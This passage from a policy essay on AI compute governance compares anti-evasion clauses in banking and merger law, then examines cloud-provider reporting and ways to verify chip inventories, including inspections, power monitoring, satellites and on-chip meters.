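An inventory would mainly require a large owner to keep records that it probably needs anyway. The treaty would burden small owners more. The owner of a cluster slightly larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, might have to move it into someone else's data center and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way, but it might be for a university that bought its own machines to keep sensitive data on site.

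### Clauses that look at purpose

The draft treaty also forbids governments from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips to evade the inventory. Other reporting laws have similar clauses, and two from the United States show that the effect of such a clause depends heavily on the role it gives to intent.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it is a crime to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" such a report. A customer who splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000 for that purpose commits a crime, even though no single deposit is large enough to report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offense is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

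In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the customer knew structuring itself was illegal. According to *Structuring*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, investigators generally hadn't collected such evidence, and the government had to drop many pending cases. Congress removed the requirement in September 1994, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer meant to evade the reporting requirement.

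An equivalent clause for AI chips would cover an owner who bought 27,000 H100s in three lots to stay below a 10,000-chip purchase limit, but not one who bought the same lots because the supplier couldn't deliver all the chips at once. A look-back window would add up the purchases in both cases without proof of purpose, provided they fell inside it.

The banking law also forbids causing a bank to file a report that contains a material misstatement or omission. For computing, this rule may be more useful than the ban on splitting transactions, because an owner who reported a new hall of 40,000 chips as "maintenance" would be giving a false description without splitting anything.

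Merger law uses intent differently. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large acquisitions and wait for a review. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any structure adopted to avoid this duty and apply the act to the substance of the deal. In an example the Federal Trade Commission printed with the rule (FTC, 2010), a buyer acquires a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts, each for four stores at $12 million, and completes them on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million threshold, but under the rule they count as one purchase for $60 million.

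A legitimate business reason doesn't always protect the companies. In 2016 Toshiba needed money quickly and sold its medical subsidiary to Canon through a specially created company, which paid $900 for all the voting shares while Canon paid about $6 billion for options and one nonvoting share. FTC staff argue that the test is whether the companies chose the structure for a benefit that came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's benefit came from that, because it got the money sooner than it would have with a normal filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been different.

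Under that test, Amazon's warehoused racks would not count as evasion, because the company stored them for lack of power. An owner who unplugged the cable between two halls just before each reporting date and reconnected it afterwards would find it much harder to offer an explanation other than evasion.

FTC staff explain that a company that buys shares worth less than the threshold doesn't violate Rule 801.90, even if it wanted to avoid a review, because the purchase is no larger in substance than in form. For the same reason, a similar clause can't make an owner report switching on idle chips if the reporting rule covers only purchases and construction. Even if the regulator disregards the label "upgrade", the owner has only switched on its own chips, which the rule doesn't require it to report. California's rule against splitting projects has the same weakness, because it works only if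 some part of the project is subject to a review duty.

Disputes over substance can also be hard to settle. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired many of its key employees. Neither a nonexclusive license nor hiring requires a merger filing, and two senators suggested that the companies had chosen the structure to avoid one. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues that the anti-avoidance rule shouldn't apply, because Groq stayed in business and could still license its technology to others. If a rule covered only purchases, a company that rented a large cluster could make a similar argument.

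HSF Kramer describes enforcement of Rule 801.90 as sporadic and confined to fairly clear cases. The penalties have also been modest. Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, and the two payments together came to less than 0.1% of the deal's price. An anti-avoidance clause adds little paperwork for honest owners, but it leaves them less certain about where their duties begin, and regulators need lawyers and internal documents to use it.

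### Duties on cloud providers

A developer that rents chips can divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that calculate a customer's use by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the seconds they ran. By this formula, 40,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilization perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. A customer that rented that many from each of three providers would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. That exceeds the old US threshold for a model, but each provider would see less than half of the threshold amount.

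The audits would therefore have to combine records from different companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing system like the one US financial institutions use against fraud, with reports to the government twice a year. Splitting work among accounts at a single provider is easier to detect because the provider can check who ultimately owns each customer.

A high total would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that the customer had trained one large model. The three jobs could be unrelated, and training across distant sites is harder than training in one place, though it is becoming easier. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

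Cloud providers already hold much of the necessary information because they bill customers for computing. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could estimate how much computing a customer used, and whether it was for training, without looking at the customer's code or data. They also anticipate a form of reclassification, in which an AI company that runs its own data centers classes its use as internal or doesn't identify itself as a customer. Their proposal would stop companies from escaping its requirements this way.

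These duties don't reveal much about idle capacity. A provider's logs show which chips nobody has rented, but a customer can rent chips and leave them idle. An owner that keeps its chips in its own building may have no outside provider. Customers could also move to countries without such a duty, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on several governments adopting it. The main drawback for customers is reduced privacy, especially if competing providers have to share records about them.

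### What each check can establish

An inventory's reliability depends on how well it can be checked. The table covers six kinds of evidence for doing so. The readiness ratings are Ansari's and run from deployable now, through near-term and needing research, to speculative.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Can it tell idle chips from active ones? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Who received chips, and roughly how many | No, but it includes chips in storage | Trade data deployable now; a full chip registry near-term |
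| Electricity use | That a site has a large, steady load | Yes, for large groups of chips | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Satellite images | That a building has the cooling equipment of a large data center | Not from ordinary images | Not rated separately |
| Inspections | Which chips are present on the day | Yes, on the day | Deployable now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a connected chip is | Only that a chip which answers has power | Near-term for software versions |
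| Metering on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Yes | Needs research |

Sales records are the only evidence in the table that routinely covers chips nobody has plugged in. With public information, it is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total.

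Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness on their own, because owners can forge papers or hide behind obscure companies. The US export bureau's records also don't show what a site holds today, because they add up past shipments. Some foreign data centers with special authorization must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and the bureau could extend these requirements to others.

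Electricity meters, by contrast, miss chips in storage but register chips that start to run. A meter can't show what the chips are doing, and Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training based on power readings. This limitation matters less at a declared AI data center, because officials already know what kind of site it is.

Satellites are most useful for finding data centers that nobody has declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, which their paper equates with 10,000 H100s. With Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other equipment, the number would be closer to 6,900. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. The equipment at a site a tenth of that size resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A group of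 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one image classifier, which found every facility above the limit and missed all four below it. That is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. An owner could also make a site harder to detect by deliberately hiding it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An ordinary image of a dark hall on a known campus would show the building and its chillers, but not whether the racks were full or the chips were running.

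Inspectors can visit a site and count its chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective, but also as expensive and intrusive. Owners could also show inspectors fake hardware. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and put non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, in their place for inspectors to see. Unpowered racks are the easiest to fake because nobody expects them to run. Inspectors should therefore ask the owner to switch on a random sample, which would also show whether "idle" chips are ready to use.

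A cheaper option is to choose chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them back within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald consider this method new but potentially very effective. It works for chips in crates as well as in racks, though it shows only that the owner still has them. It would need a central registry, secure storage at US embassies and staff who could recognize a counterfeit.

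Officials could check a chip's location by having it respond to a coded message from a server at a known location. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. But a chip without power can't respond, and officials couldn't treat a missing response as proof that a chip was idle, because it could be in storage, switched off, broken or smuggled abroad.

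A meter on the chip that counted operations would measure its use directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Secure meters would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and then about four more years to reach enough chips. They would come mostly with new chips, so they would be of little use for an old stock of H100s that an owner switches on in 2027.

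Devices outside the chip suit existing capacity better, because owners could add them to machines they already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a broader check that records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center. The operator would later have to match this record to the work it declared. This could expose undeclared work in a declared cluster, but the proposal does not cover hidden hardware.

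Baker and colleagues judge that people could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need less preparation than these methods. They may be particularly useful against false labels, since the engineers who install 10,000 chips know whether the work was maintenance. Whether they would speak up depends on their loyalty and on how many people know.

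Combining weak evidence can produce a fairly strong check. For the company with 30,000 H100s, sales records would show how many chips it had bought, the meter would show that only about two-thirds were running, and an inspection could confirm that the rest were in their racks. A later jump in electricity use would then suggest that the company had switched on the idle chips. Replacing old chips with faster ones would not change the meter reading, but the purchase would appear in the sales records.

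### Burden, secrecy and what to count

Industry groups objected to much lighter requirements than these in 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told the Commerce Department that quarterly reports on large models and clusters would be too burdensome. It asked for reports once or twice a year, and 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. The department had estimated that reporting would take about 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. CCIA called this a vast underestimate.

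Even if the true figure were ten times as high, each company would need only about two full-time employees. A cluster at the proposed threshold would contain about 101,000 H100s and cost roughly $3.2 billion at mid-2025 prices. The cost of reporting is therefore a weak objection for these owners, although quarterly reports might still give the government little information that annual ones wouldn't.

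CCIA also noted that the proposal was unclear about clusters that owners had already reported and were still running. It wanted these owners to "affirm continued operation" if there had been no developments since, instead of filing a detailed report. That would save work, but it would let owners decide what counts as a development. An owner who considered switching on 10,000 installed chips routine could honestly affirm that nothing had changed. A short form listing the number of chips installed and the number running would avoid this with almost no extra work.

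Confidentiality is a more serious concern. CCIA objected to sending sensitive answers by email and asked for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. A full inventory would be even more sensitive, because its list of sites, serial numbers and network links would help a thief, a rival or a hostile government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Regulators can reduce the risk by publishing only totals, as the EU does for data centers, and by not collecting code or data when a chip count is enough.

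Other critics think computing power is the wrong thing to measure. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a US technology think tank, argued in its 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that a model trained with less computing power but better performance could be more dangerous than a larger one. It wanted reporting to depend on what models can do. It also warned that open-source projects, whose contributors may be informal and spread across countries, would struggle with questions about who owns a model.

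Defenders of computing thresholds answered that the thresholds are only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published that autumn, proposes that governments use computing power to decide which models to test, and base restrictions only on the results. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and small companies would find it hardest to pay. A performance threshold also can't replace a report on hardware, because a cluster has no abilities to test until someone trains or runs a model on it.

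Better algorithms strengthen the critics' case about models. Scher and colleagues point out that improvements in algorithms and data rapidly increase the capability developers can get from a given amount of computation. A developer could therefore stay below the 2023 US threshold of 10^26 operations and still match an older model whose training exceeded it.

A cluster threshold might still identify that developer, because leading companies also need chips for experiments and serving customers. But a smaller cluster can also train a powerful model. About 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the old US cluster threshold, could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months at 40% of their rated speed. If algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to keep lowering the threshold to cover clusters that can train models with the same abilities.

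Lower thresholds cover smaller owners, for whom reporting costs more relative to what they own, and make evasion harder to detect. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. One compromise in the draft's notes is to cover clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 over the next thirty. This would give small owners more time to comply, but also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do so.
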